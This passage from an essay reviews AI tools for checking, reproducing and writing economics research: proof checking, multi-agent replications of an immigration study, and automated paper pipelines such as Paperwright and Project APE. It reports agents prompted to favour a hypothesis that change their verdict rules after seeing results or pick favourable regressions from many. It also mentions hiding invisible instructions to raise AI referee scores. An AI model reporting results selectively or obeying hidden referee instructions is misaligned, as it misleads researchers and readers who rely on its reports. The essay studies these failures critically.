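| Kocherlakota (1992) | Proof is sound | Essentially correct | Found the error |
| Miao and Wang (2018) | Missed the problem | Found the problem | Found the problem |
| Stachurski and Toda (2019) | Proof is sound | Proof is correct | Found the main gaps |

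Refine, which Toda tried only on Tirole's paper, listed several issues, none of them serious. The models' answers improved when he pointed to the weak step. ChatGPT and Claude then both identified the step as unjustified. After several more prompts, ChatGPT produced a counterexample with a complete proof, but Claude's counterexample violated one of Tirole's assumptions. Gemini's answers continued to support the proof until Toda uploaded his published correction.

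Toda concludes that AI makes suspected flaws easier to check but does not reliably find them. His results for Tirole's paper support this, but those for two of the other papers fit less well. The proof in Kocherlakota's paper wrongly assumes that a sequence of numbers that does not converge must keep making steps of at least some fixed size. The sequence sin(√t) is a counterexample because it swings between −1 and 1 forever while its steps shrink toward zero. After t = 10,000, none is larger than 0.005. Gemini and Claude came up with this example only after Toda challenged them. ChatGPT found the mistake from the first prompt, gave a similar example, and proved the original result in a way that Toda considers more elegant than his own published correction.

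That first prompt named the proposition to check, so ChatGPT did not have to search the whole paper. The correction had also been public since 2023 and might have been in ChatGPT's training data, although its different proof suggests that it was not just repeating the correction. Toda's conclusion therefore rests mainly on one paper. An early version of his correction to that paper had been online since July 2025, but if ChatGPT had drawn on it, its first answer should have been better.

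Experience with a later model is more encouraging. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed that all five were real. One was in his own paper, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that a proof described certain functions incorrectly. He had long wondered about the calculations in that part of the paper. Nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

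Another approach is to have a computer check every step of a proof, so that nobody has to suspect the right step first. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to translate papers on economics and computation into Lean, a language that allows this checking. The project has found unstated assumptions, minor mistakes and true theorems with incorrect proofs, but no fatal errors so far. Lean would not accept Tirole's step without a justification. It would be less help with Miao and Wang's paper, where the dispute is over whether what they call a bubble meets the standard definition.

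### Weak models, too much trust or a hard problem

Old models and the awkward chat setup probably explain most of the 37%. Better models also find more errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, built a benchmark for AI systems that check policy research, including papers written by AI. By February 2026 the best models found five in six of the errors, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about 18 months earlier. In July, Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% on the part of the benchmark with a single error to find. The models Wiebe and Toda tested are older, so their results may already be out of date. But the benchmark's errors come from a fixed list of types, and a high score on those may not carry over to a problem like the one in Moretti's event study, which Wiebe calls subtle.

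People with ChatGPT were free to ignore it, so a weak model alone can't explain why they found fewer major errors than people without it. They may have trusted its answers too much, or spent time writing prompts while the other teams read code. There is little direct evidence for either explanation. In the 2025 draft, the teams that used ChatGPT less found more errors, which seemed to suggest too much trust. In the published version, those teams found fewer errors, and the difference could be chance. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that teams without AI may have tried harder because they could not leave any responsibility to ChatGPT.

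The difficulty of the task also seems to matter. The GPT models did worse on Moretti's methods than on his code even though Wiebe had told them where to look, and the human teams missed most of the errors in their studies. But some errors go unnoticed only because nobody looks for them. Toda says ten reviewers and advisers at four journals assessed one of his papers, and he believes none of them read the proofs.

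AI can help find these errors even if its judgement is worse than an expert's. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI agents reviewed statistical analyses that people had also reviewed. The agents found bugs that corrupted the results without stopping the code. They also found reported numbers that the submitted code did not produce. The human reviewers had not raised these problems, and their comments overlapped little with the agents' comments.

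Whether this saves time depends on how many false alarms come with the real errors. Wiebe and Toda used only results with known flaws, so a model that flagged every result as wrong would have done well in both tests. In the 2024 experiment, the teams using ChatGPT did not report significantly more false errors than the others, but many of the teams directing it reported no errors. Durrett writes that in the audit of astrophysics papers, people ended up spending their time correcting the AI's mistakes. A better test would give a current agent complete replication packages, some with serious errors and some without. Specialists who did not know which packages had errors would then judge every problem the agent reported.

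## Whether different runs reach the same conclusion from the same data

Two analyses can both be free of errors and still give opposite answers. Suppose researchers want to know whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. They have surveys from two countries in two years, with these invented results:

| | Immigrants, 1996 | Immigrants, 2006 | Support, 1996 | Support, 2006 |
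|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5% | 10% | 60% | 58% |
| Country B | 15% | 20% | 70% | 68% |

One analyst compares the two countries within each year. Country B has 10 points more immigrants and 10 points more support, so each extra point of immigration goes with 1 point more support. Another analyst compares each country with its own past. Immigration rose by 5 points and support fell by 2, so each extra point goes with 0.4 points less support.

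The second analyst can object that country B may be more supportive for other reasons, such as its wealth. The first can reply that much else changed between 1996 and 2006. Neither has made a mistake. With real data, they would also have to choose which countries, years and survey questions to include.

### Seventy-three human teams

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave this question to 161 researchers in 73 teams. The teams had surveys from 31 countries between 1985 and 2016, with six questions about whether the government should provide things like jobs, health care and housing. They also had data on the share of immigrants in the population (the stock) and the change in that share (the flow). Each team submitted a plan before running its analysis.

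The teams produced 1,253 regressions with usable results. A little more than half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for stock and flow, for a total of 89. The teams rejected the hypothesis that immigration reduces support in 54 of these conclusions, supported it in 23 and judged it untestable with these data in 12.

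Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, since immigration might affect support for housing and pensions differently. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, not to find the best test. Engzell's point probably explains only part of the spread in the estimates. Breznau and colleagues had recorded which survey question and immigration measure each regression used, along with about a hundred other choices and team characteristics, but these left 95% of the variation unexplained.

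It is also unclear whether the researchers' own views on immigration affected their results. The original study found no significant link. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalysed the same data and reported that teams in favour of immigration found more positive effects. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) traced that result to a coding error that had dropped 80 data points from four teams. With the error corrected, the link was no longer significant. Borjas and Breznau have published a response.

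### Twenty runs each of Claude Code and Codex

For *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave the same question and survey data to Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent did the task twenty times with no memory of earlier runs. In every run it had to write a plan, carry it out and choose a verdict. The prompt mentioned that an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have encouraged the agents to reach the same verdict.

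Alizadeh and colleagues write that Claude Code showed nearly three times as much methodological diversity as the human teams. That ratio compares the number of regressions, which averaged 53 per run for Claude Code, 18 for Codex, and about 16 for a random sample of 20 human teams. But running many variations within one analysis is different from disagreeing with other analysts. The agents varied less than people did in their choice of countries. All but one of the 40 plans used a similar group of 17 to 22 advanced welfare states, while a fifth of the human teams included Eastern Europe. The prompt had asked for a focus on advanced welfare states, so this may be weak evidence of the agents' own preferences.

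The researchers then repeated the experiment with two other prompts. One told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The other told it to try several defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The table shows the average share of estimates of each kind, and how many runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

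| Analyst and prompt | Significantly negative | Not significant | Significantly positive | Concluded "support" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams (sample of 20) | 22.1% | 58.5% | 19.4% | 23 of 89 (all teams) |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 60.8% | 15.8% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, assigned view | 26.5% | 63.9% | 9.7% | 4 of 20 |
| Codex, told to favour the hypothesis | 24.7% | 70.3% | 5.0% | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 77.5% | 3.8% | 2 of 20 |
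| Claude Code, assigned view | 18.6% | 74.9% | 6.6% | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to favour the hypothesis | 26.0% | 69.7% | 4.3% | 18 of 20 |

With the neutral prompt, 35 of the 40 runs did not support the hypothesis. Codex's mix of estimates was close to the humans' mix, while Claude Code found far fewer positive effects.

The verdicts in the table come from people who read each conclusion. An automatic coding in the paper's appendix contradicts them. It assigns more than 60% of each agent's regressions to runs that supported the hypothesis, which is more than two or three runs could have produced. The human reading is probably right, so results that rely on the automatic coding are doubtful, such as the claim that Claude Code's choices of method largely determined its verdicts.

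### When the estimates stay the same and the verdict changes

When instructed to favour the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 runs, up from 2. Its estimates changed little, and about 70% were still not significant. Claude Code mainly changed how it interpreted them.

In many of the neutral runs, Claude Code's plan included a rule for the verdict, such as requiring at least four of the six survey questions to show a significant negative effect. With the new instruction, 12 of the 20 plans had no such rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in support. In another run, Claude Code adopted a new rule after seeing the results, counting how many estimates were negative whether or not they were significant. The new instruction changed the conclusions but barely changed the results in the tables.

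Codex's verdicts changed much less. The share of its estimates that were significantly positive fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, which Alizadeh and colleagues also take as a sign that the instruction did not steer its choice of regressions. But the instruction favoured negative effects, so steering would reduce the share of positive estimates. The drop could still be due to chance, because the uncertainty ranges overlap.

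Assigning a view had no clear effect on either agent, but twenty runs can only reveal large effects. If the view really raised Claude Code's support from 10% to 25%, the researchers would need about 100 runs with each prompt for a good chance of detecting the increase.

In another experiment on the same immigration question, the agents' assigned views did affect their results. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, assigned opposing views to agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Each agent fitted ten regressions in each of ten rounds, looking at the results after each round, and then chose one of the 100 as its final report. Agents with pro-immigration views tended to report positive effects, and agents with anti-immigration views tended to report negative ones. The gap was 72% as large as the one between human teams with opposing views. Auspurg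 and Brüderl dispute the human result, which affects this comparison but not the finding that the agents differed. A smaller gap remained even when the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with people's attitudes.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. In the first round, agents with opposing views got nearly identical estimates, and the gap grew as they decided what to try next. For example, when two agents saw almost the same negative estimate, the anti-immigration agent took it as evidence for the hypothesis, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and decided to compare each country with its own past. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, agents had to plan before seeing any results and report all their regressions, so their views had less opportunity to influence the outcome.

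*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found something similar in almost 5,000 runs on three other datasets, using older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But when agents were pushed to search for supporting results, their support for the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher than that of agents told it was implausible. An AI auditor that rejected faulty runs narrowed this gap but did not close it.

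Reviewers have trouble catching this kind of selection. In the study by Miao and colleagues, 86% of the final reports passed an AI review, and most human reviewers approved 31 of the 40 they checked. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen regression but not the 99 that the agent had discarded. They also agreed only weakly with one another about which analyses were sound.

### One stock fund and 150 agents

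In finance, a single analytical choice can determine the conclusion. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents every trade in a large US stock fund from 2015 to 2024, about seven billion rows including price quotes. The agents tested six hypotheses, including whether trading volume had changed.

Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6% a year. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation between agents. Both results can be right because the fund's price rose over the decade, and a rise of about 11% a year would account for the whole gap. The dollar figure shows how much money changes hands, but the hypothesis did not specify which measure to use.

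The language model also influenced the agents' choices. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one standard statistic, while every agent running Opus 4.6 used another. Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers comment on the reports. Many agents revised their work, but the range of estimates barely changed.

Showing the agents the five top-rated reports brought many estimates closer together, mostly through imitation. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the agents had found a reason to prefer one measure, they should have moved in the same direction.

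### What a single run can show

A single run is one draw from a distribution of possible results. Suppose Claude Code supports the immigration hypothesis in 10% of runs, as it did with the neutral prompt. A researcher who runs it once will probably see no support. One who keeps trying will get at least one supporting run in ten attempts 65% of the time:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, an agent's search of 100 regressions took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A published report of only the one supporting run could be accurate in every detail and still give a false impression.

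A single run can also mislead in demonstrations of reproduction. Alizadeh and colleagues asked their agents to reproduce 72 published coefficients from the earlier immigration study. With the original code, the agents succeeded every time. When Codex had the methods and the published results but no code, two of five runs matched nearly all the numbers and two matched almost none. A demonstration based on either of the best runs would suggest that Codex could do this reliably. Access to the published results may also have guided the successful runs.

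Mollick's reproduction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also only one sample of the possible results, as is any single failure. Gao and Xiao ran their agents only once on each of the 324 finance and accounting papers in their other study, and they acknowledge that they don't know how much the results would change if other agents repeated the work. An average over hundreds of papers is still informative, but the conclusion about any one paper might change on a second run.

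Very small choices can change a run's result. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that language models gave different results even with identical prompts and settings. One cause was that the code sorted records with the same date differently between runs, so a different record counted as the first.

### Fixed plans

Conclusions differed among the human teams and among the forty neutral runs, even though plans were written in advance for all of them, which should stop an agent from changing its method after seeing the results. The agents also departed from their plans. Claude Code's plans implied about 20 regressions per run, but it ran more than twice that many. Codex ran between 2 and 58, though its plans implied 14 to 21.

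A stricter plan would name the main regression and the rule for turning its result into a verdict, and ordinary code could then apply that rule. This would have prevented much of the change in Claude Code's verdicts. But it would not stop a researcher from trying many plans in private and registering the one that worked. Registering the plan before the data exist would solve that, but much of economics relies on already available data.

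### Repeated runs

Repeating the analysis shows how much the results vary, but it can't correct an error that every run shares. Suppose each run's estimate is off by a random amount, typically 0.05, plus a shared error of 0.02. Averaging 100 runs reduces the random error to about 0.005, so the average looks precise, but it is still off by about 0.02.

Gao and Xiao found signs that agents tend to choose the same methods. All 150 agents fitted a trend line to the data, while 58% of the human teams in a similar study calculated relative changes, which no agent did. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. In a separate check with Codex, 34 of 35 agents measured volume in shares. Someone who used only Codex might have taken this close agreement to mean that the question was settled.

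*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* recommends using models from at least two providers, which would have revealed the disagreement about volume. This would not reveal mistakes that both providers' models make. In the immigration study, an automatic search of the code suggests that both agents always controlled for national income, while only 8% of the human teams' regressions did. If that control were a mistake, adding the second agent would have made it look better supported.

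### Reporting every specification

A researcher can also run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. Gao and Xiao built a system for this after their experiment with the 150 agents. One agent lists the possible choices for a published paper, another judges which are valid, and a third runs the combinations. They tried it on ten papers in information systems, finance and economics, at a median cost of $56 per paper. Depending on the paper, the main finding kept its direction and stayed significant in zero to 78% of regressions. In one paper the share was 58% with the published definition of the outcome and 2% with an alternative, so readers know to examine how the outcome is defined.

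These percentages depend on what is on the list. Each regression counts once, so ten nearly identical ways of choosing the sample have more weight than one very different way of measuring the outcome. A choice that no agent thinks of does not count at all. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' analyses did not fit the fixed list used to classify them.

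Miao and colleagues instead measure how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that agents produce. Their m-value is twice the share of those analyses with estimates at least as extreme in the same direction. If 30 of 1,000 analyses give an estimate at least as high as the published one, m is 0.06. For the immigration question, 13.5% of the human teams' estimates had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected if people chose their analyses the way the agents did.

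Miao and colleagues interpret low m-values as a sign of selective reporting. But the human teams had submitted plans in advance, and Breznau and colleagues had promised them co-authorship whatever they found. About 20% of the human regressions also used methods that the agents never tried. So a low m-value may only mean that people used different, and perhaps better, methods than the agents did.

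Shared habits would matter more if most researchers used the same agent. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that 20% used coding agents every week, and 86% of those used Claude Code. The survey recruited people by offering access to Claude, so both figures may be too high. If many economists let the same agent choose their regressions, their papers could agree because of a choice the agent made and none of them examined.

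## From reproducing a study to writing a whole paper

An agent that reproduces a study starts with a question someone else chose, data someone else collected and a published number to match. To write a new paper, it has to choose the question, find the data, judge whether its result is right without a published number to check it against, and explain that result to readers. During 2026, researchers first gave agents some of these steps and then all of them.

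### Adding new elections to an old study

In Grossmann's *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?* (2026), an interview from February, the Stanford political scientist Andy Hall describes a trial in which he supplied the question and the method and Claude Code did most of the rest. In 2020 Hall and his coauthors had studied whether mailing a ballot to every registered voter helps one party. Counties in California, Utah and Washington adopted the policy in different years, so they could compare counties that already had it with counties that did not. Turnout rose by about two percentage points. The Democrats' share of the vote rose by less than one point, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect that would matter politically. Data from later elections could make the estimate more precise.

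Around the end of 2025, soon after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, Hall gave Claude the paper and its replication package and had it write instructions for Claude Code. The instructions listed the data to collect, including web addresses, the analyses to run and the Python packages to use. Claude Code first reproduced the published results exactly. It then collected the new election results, identified the additional counties that had adopted the policy, reran the regressions and wrote a paper. Hall did little except tell it to continue after each step, and the work took about an hour. The estimated effect on the Democrats' share became slightly smaller and more precise.

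Another researcher, Graham Strauss, then did the same extension by hand. He found that Claude had left out some elections for governor and the Senate, although the instructions included them. Of the 30 California counties that had adopted the policy since the first study, Claude dated 29 correctly and put Imperial County a year too early. Strauss had made the same mistake at first, because the county's website was confusing. Neither error changed the estimate much.

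Claude also failed to mention a new state law that brought in postal voting almost everywhere in California after 2020. It followed Hall's definition, which counted only counties that had joined an earlier programme. This omission looks more serious than the missing elections, because if the comparison counties also post a ballot to every voter, comparing them with the others no longer measures the effect of doing so. Hall says that most research assistants would have missed the law too, though an exceptional one would have raised it.

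He thought the worst part was the new analyses Claude had proposed in addition to the extension. They weren't wrong, but he would have told a graduate student to redo them. He also had a low opinion of the write-up.

Strauss's audit was informative because he collected the data himself. Missing elections cause no error message, and a reader of the finished paper sees only the elections that Claude included. Hall also points out that his project was close to a best case, since the government publishes the data in good order and the method already existed. The economist Joshua Gans spent a year on much more open-ended AI-led projects. He published some of the papers, had others rejected and was disappointed overall.

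### Mollick's two papers of 2026

Ethan Mollick's 2025 trial only reproduced an existing paper, but he has since let agents choose the question as well. In April 2026 he gave GPT-5.5, running in Codex, his crowdfunding data. According to the summary of *Sign of the Future* on Mihail Velikov's website, the data consisted of hundreds of files in several formats that Mollick had never got around to analysing. He asked for an interesting new hypothesis, sophisticated tests and an academic paper with a literature review. GPT-5.5 Pro commented on the draft, and he passed the comments to Codex. He wrote four prompts in total and never edited the text.

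In One Useful Thing's *Sign of the future*, Mollick reports that the literature and the statistics were all real, and that he would have been very happy if a second-year PhD student had written the paper. He complained that the hypothesis was "not that interesting" and that the sophisticated methods did not remove the usual doubts about causation. In an invented example, projects with a video might raise more money because the video persuades people, or because founders who make one also work harder on everything else. More statistics can't always separate these explanations if nobody recorded how hard the founders worked.

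In June Mollick tried Claude 5 Fable. With one prompt and one round of feedback, it produced what he called the most sophisticated social science paper he had seen from an AI. He named no weaknesses himself, and said in a comment on One Useful Thing that he hadn't read the whole paper. Instead he had GPT-5.5 Pro review it. The review praised the empirical setting but recommended major revisions, mainly because Fable had not registered the strongest claims in advance and because several central concepts were fragile.

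Mollick describes these as the kind of flaws that authors normally fix during peer review. That may be true of the fragile concepts, but rewriting can't turn a claim that Fable made after seeing the results into one it made beforehand. Fable could present the claim as exploratory, or someone could test it on new data.

An AI report's recommendation is weak evidence of a paper's quality. Backman, a researcher who uses AI to improve his drafts, found AI reports too negative. According to the summary of *Feedback Machines* on Velikov's website, one AI report recommended major revisions to a paper that a leading finance journal had already published. The specific objections in a report are more useful because a reader can check them.

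### Paperwright

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, built a system in August 2026 that tries to include this checking. Furman, in *AI-Generated Economics Papers*, describes how the system, called Paperwright, takes a topic and runs Claude through every stage without further human help:

1. Claude turns the topic, often a single line, into a question worth a paper.
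2. It reads the literature and gathers data.
3. It writes a plan for the analysis, which the system time-stamps, and only then produces results.
4. It writes the paper and sends it to simulated referees, who review it blind.
5. It checks every number, quotation and citation against its source. The system holds back a paper if it can't trace one of the numbers.
6. It delivers the paper with a replication package.

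On the morning of an interview in November, Furman typed one sentence about the effects of Britain's minimum wage. Three hours later, after teaching a class and having lunch, he had a 90-page paper, as he says in *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026).

The fifth stage checks for invented figures and references, a well-known fault of language models. It doesn't test whether a number belongs in the argument. In Hall's extension, every vote share would have passed the same check, but the check would not have caught the missing Senate elections.

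The time-stamped plan seems to have worked in at least one of the five papers Furman has posted. That paper concerns who buys new US government debt and what this costs the government. The plan was to use surprises in the Treasury's announcements, but the test failed because the Treasury gives so much guidance beforehand that the announcements contain hardly any news. According to the summary on Furman's site, the paper reports this failure in full. An author without a recorded plan could have dropped the test without telling anyone.

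Furman warns that nobody has verified, edited or reviewed the papers, and that they may contain mistakes.

### Data centres and electricity prices

The Paperwright paper of 2 October 2026 examines whether a county's first data centre raises electricity prices there. The answer matters because data centres use a lot of power, and other customers could have to pay for the new lines and power stations.

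Much of this paper's design came from the prompt, which is about 210 words long and appears on Furman's site. It states the question, names the source of the price data, suggests using permits for backup diesel generators to date each opening, lists the statistical methods, and asks for a theoretical model with at least three propositions. Claude still had to assemble the data, make the methods work and write 65 pages.

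Claude dated the first data centre in 182 counties between 2001 and 2024. Over the following six years, household prices changed by −0.4 log points (a log point is roughly 1%), with a standard error of 0.7. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from −1.8 to +1.0.

The paper also gives a more cautious range of about −5 to +4.5, presumably because the counties that attracted data centres might have followed a different trend anyway. For a household that pays $150 a month, the first range runs from saving about $2.60 a month to paying $1.50 more, and the second from saving about $7.30 to paying $6.90 more. Someone who reads only that Claude found "no detectable change" might not realise that an extra $80 a year is still possible.

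Industrial electricity prices fell where the data centre was large. The paper attributes this to a change in who buys the power. If factories in a county buy 100 units at 8 cents each and a data centre then buys another 100 at 6 cents, the average industrial price falls to 7 cents, although no factory pays less.

After two rounds of simulated refereeing, two problems remained. One is that the main estimate compares counties, but utilities charge the prices. If a utility charges the same price in ten counties and a data centre in one of them raises that price by 3%, the price rises in all ten, and a comparison among them shows no effect. Comparisons with counties served by other utilities would still show the increase, but mixing the two kinds of comparison biases the estimate towards zero, which could produce the kind of result that Claude found.

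The other problem is that public records don't show how much electricity each facility uses. A county's first data centre may have been a modest building from 2005, and its effect on prices would reveal little about the much larger ones being built for AI today. Claude's referees deserve credit for identifying both problems, and the summary mentions them. But the first is serious enough that a human referee might well have refused to accept the paper until the author redid the main estimate by utility.

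### A thousand papers from Zurich

Five papers are too few to show how often such a system goes wrong. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) at the University of Zurich produced 1,000 papers between January and April 2026. Governments adopt far more policies than researchers can study. David Yanagizawa-Drott, who launched the project, wants to know whether AI could evaluate them cheaply and reliably.

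Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, looks for a policy change that could serve as a natural experiment, downloads public data, writes the analysis in R, drafts the paper and revises it. According to the summary of *Project APE* on Velikov's website, eleven models from seven companies rank the ideas, review the drafts and audit the code, so that no model assesses its own work. *HLER* (2026), which describes a rival system with people involved, argues that this degree of automation leads to invented hypotheses and too few checks on whether a study is feasible.

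The finished papers enter a tournament against articles from the *American Economic Review* and one of its sister journals, *AEJ: Economic Policy*. A small Google model, at first Gemini 3 Flash and later Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compares two papers and picks the better one. It is not told which one an AI wrote. Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) explains that the model is given each pair in both orders, since language models can favour a paper because of its position.

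The results determine a rating with two parts, an estimate of the paper's quality and the uncertainty around it. The ranking uses the estimate minus three times the uncertainty, so a paper can't reach the top with a couple of lucky wins. A paper with an estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of 2 scores 19, while one with an estimate of 28 and an uncertainty of 5 scores 13. The human papers won about 83% of their matches.

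A tournament can only show which of two papers the judge prefers, and both could be wrong. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott write that until recently they didn't know how good the 1,000 papers were, because they couldn't afford to have experts read them all. So they listed the kinds of errors a policy paper can contain and had an AI verifier look for them. The verifier is supposed to check claims that have a definite answer. For example, if a paper reports that it used census data and found an effect of 15 percentage points, the verifier should check whether it used those data and whether the analysis gives that number.

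None of the 1,000 papers was free of errors, and 842 had at least one severe error, according to the article in *The Economist* that Cowen quotes. Some of these errors invalidated a paper's main result, but the article doesn't say how many.

The true number could be higher or lower than 842. The best verifiers now find almost every error when a paper contains only one, but they miss more when it contains several, as many of these papers probably do. Any false alarms would mean the true number is lower. The verifiers' confidence doesn't help sort out the doubtful cases, because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found it too unreliable for deciding which papers a person should check. Still, with a count this high, false alarms would have to be very common for the APE papers to look dependable. All of the papers came from a pipeline that already included AI reviews and code audits, so passing those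 checks in early 2026 was not a sign that a paper was sound.

### Why 84% and 10% are hard to compare

To see how human economists would do, *The Economist* worked with the company Refine on the check of 100 papers from the top five journals described earlier. One in ten had a grave error. The rate for the AI papers was eight times as high, but the article warns that the two exercises are not directly comparable.

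The biggest difference is selection. The APE figure covers nearly everything the system produced, while the human papers had been through years of seminars, revisions and refereeing at journals that reject most submissions. Suppose economists write 1,000 drafts and half of them contain a grave error. If journals accept one in five of the sound drafts and one in fifty of the flawed ones, they publish 100 sound papers and 10 flawed ones. About 9% of the published papers are then flawed, compared with 50% of the drafts.

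However, selection on this scale would not close the gap. The same journals would accept about 32 of the 158 APE papers without a severe error and 17 of the 842 with one, so 35% of the accepted papers would have a severe error. These acceptance rates are invented, and the real ones could be quite different.

The checks also differed. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's verifier worked from their list of errors, while a person reviewed Refine's results and could discard false alarms. There is no reason to think that "severe" on one scale means the same as "grave" on the other. Refine may also have missed errors in empirical papers. According to Princeton BCF (2025), a summary of a talk by Refine's founder, Ben Golub, the software often could not read tables and figures properly at that time. Finally, the top five journals publish a good deal of pure theory, while every APE paper analyses data,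 so the two groups of papers had different opportunities for error.

A fair comparison would use the same verifier and the same definition of a severe error to check APE papers and human working papers about similar policies, before any journal had accepted or rejected them.

### Are ideas the main weakness?

Hall and Mollick both thought the agents were better at carrying out a study than at thinking of one. Li (2026) tried to measure the difference in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, using 912 APE papers and 41 of the human papers from the tournament.

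To judge the ideas alone, Li had a language model summarise each paper's question and approach in 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two other models, trained on thousands of past publication decisions, then estimated how likely each idea was to be exceptional. The average was 47.1% for the human papers and 16.5% for the AI papers. To judge the execution, Li had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite grade the full papers out of five. The human papers averaged 4.38 and the AI papers 3.84.

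Li compared the two gaps by dividing each by the typical spread between papers, which gives 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution. The ideas' share of the total is:

2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90) = 0.71

This is the source of the finding that 71% of the gap lies in ideas. Only 7 of the AI papers (fewer than 1%) beat the typical human paper on both measures, whereas about a quarter of the human papers would if the two measures were unrelated.

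The details match Hall's experience. The AI papers were about as good as the human ones at robustness checks (3.91 against 3.98) and furthest behind at explaining why an effect occurs (3.32 against 4.20). They were also much less varied. Difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy with how it changed elsewhere, was used in 74% of the AI papers but only 24% of the human ones. APE instructs its agent to look for policy changes, which probably explains part of this. Claude might have had more varied ideas with different instructions.

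The 71% is much less reliable than it looks. The models that graded the ideas had learned what journals publish, and journals had already published the human papers, so a large gap was likely from the start. One of the two models put 30 of the 41 human papers in its top category, which is meant for the five leading journals, although only 9 of them came from those journals. Li also acknowledges that both models had learned mainly from management research.

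The grades may understate the execution gap, because Gemini graded the papers' descriptions of their methods and did not audit the code. If the verifier is right that most APE papers contain a severe error, an execution grade of 3.84 out of 5 is generous, and a grader that caught those errors might have found execution to be the larger problem. Even the tournament's rankings followed the execution grades more closely than the idea grades (correlations of 0.40 and 0.22). Li attributes this to the tournament's judge reading whole papers, which seems right, but it also means that whether ideas or execution appear to be the larger problem depends on what the grader reads.

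Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, tested whether AI papers do better on heavily studied subjects. He took the tournament scores of 981 APE papers and 41 human ones from April 2026. He used software to measure how similar in meaning each paper's abstract was to about 1.7 million economics abstracts published since 2000. A paper is in a crowded field if the 100 abstracts most similar to its own are very close to it in meaning.

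The AI papers scored higher in crowded fields. An increase of one standard deviation in crowding went with 45 more points on the Elo scale used in chess, which raises a paper's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to about 56%. This effect is small compared with the average gap of 480 points between human and AI papers. It may still make these systems less useful, because policies that hundreds of economists have already studied are the least in need of another evaluation.

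For the human papers, the estimated increase was only 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −34 to 56. That range includes the 45 points found for the AI papers, so the sample of 41 papers is too small to support *The Economist*'s report that people performed equally well however large the literature was. Gemini, which judged the papers, may also simply prefer familiar subjects, in which case the AI papers in crowded fields were no better than the rest. Zampa thinks this can't be the whole explanation, because the same preference should have helped the human papers, but he calls the evidence suggestive and recommends repeating the test with human judges.

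### What AI referees can establish

Almost everything known about the quality of these papers comes from other AI systems. An AI wrote the APE papers and an AI ranked them, Li and Zampa relied on AI grades, and an AI counted the errors. Whether this is a problem depends on what the referee has to decide.

A referee with access to the files can answer some questions in a way that anyone can check, such as whether a cited article exists, whether a number in a table matches the code's output, or whether the code drops observations that were kept according to the text. A person can confirm a reported mismatch in minutes. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested agents that write papers about AI, concludes that scores from an AI reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, cannot be trusted on their own. Reviews that included the code and outputs revealed kinds of failure that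 the scores had not.

Failing to find an error is weaker evidence, and an AI referee is least reliable when the error is in the reasoning. Toda's models, for example, mostly had to be told which step of a famous proof to doubt. The errors Strauss found would also be hard to spot, because a referee would have to know which elections took place, look up when Imperial County really changed its system, and realise that a state law had made the comparison group unsuitable. An agent with web access could do all of this, but only if it collected the data again instead of reading the paper.

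Overall scores are the least reliable. *Just Ask the Model* cites research showing that AI evaluations vary between models, over time, and with small changes in the wording of the task. Authors can also raise their scores by adding instructions to the referee in invisible text. AI reviews cover a narrower range of themes than human ones. If Paperwright's referees are Claude, like its author, they may share the author's blind spots.

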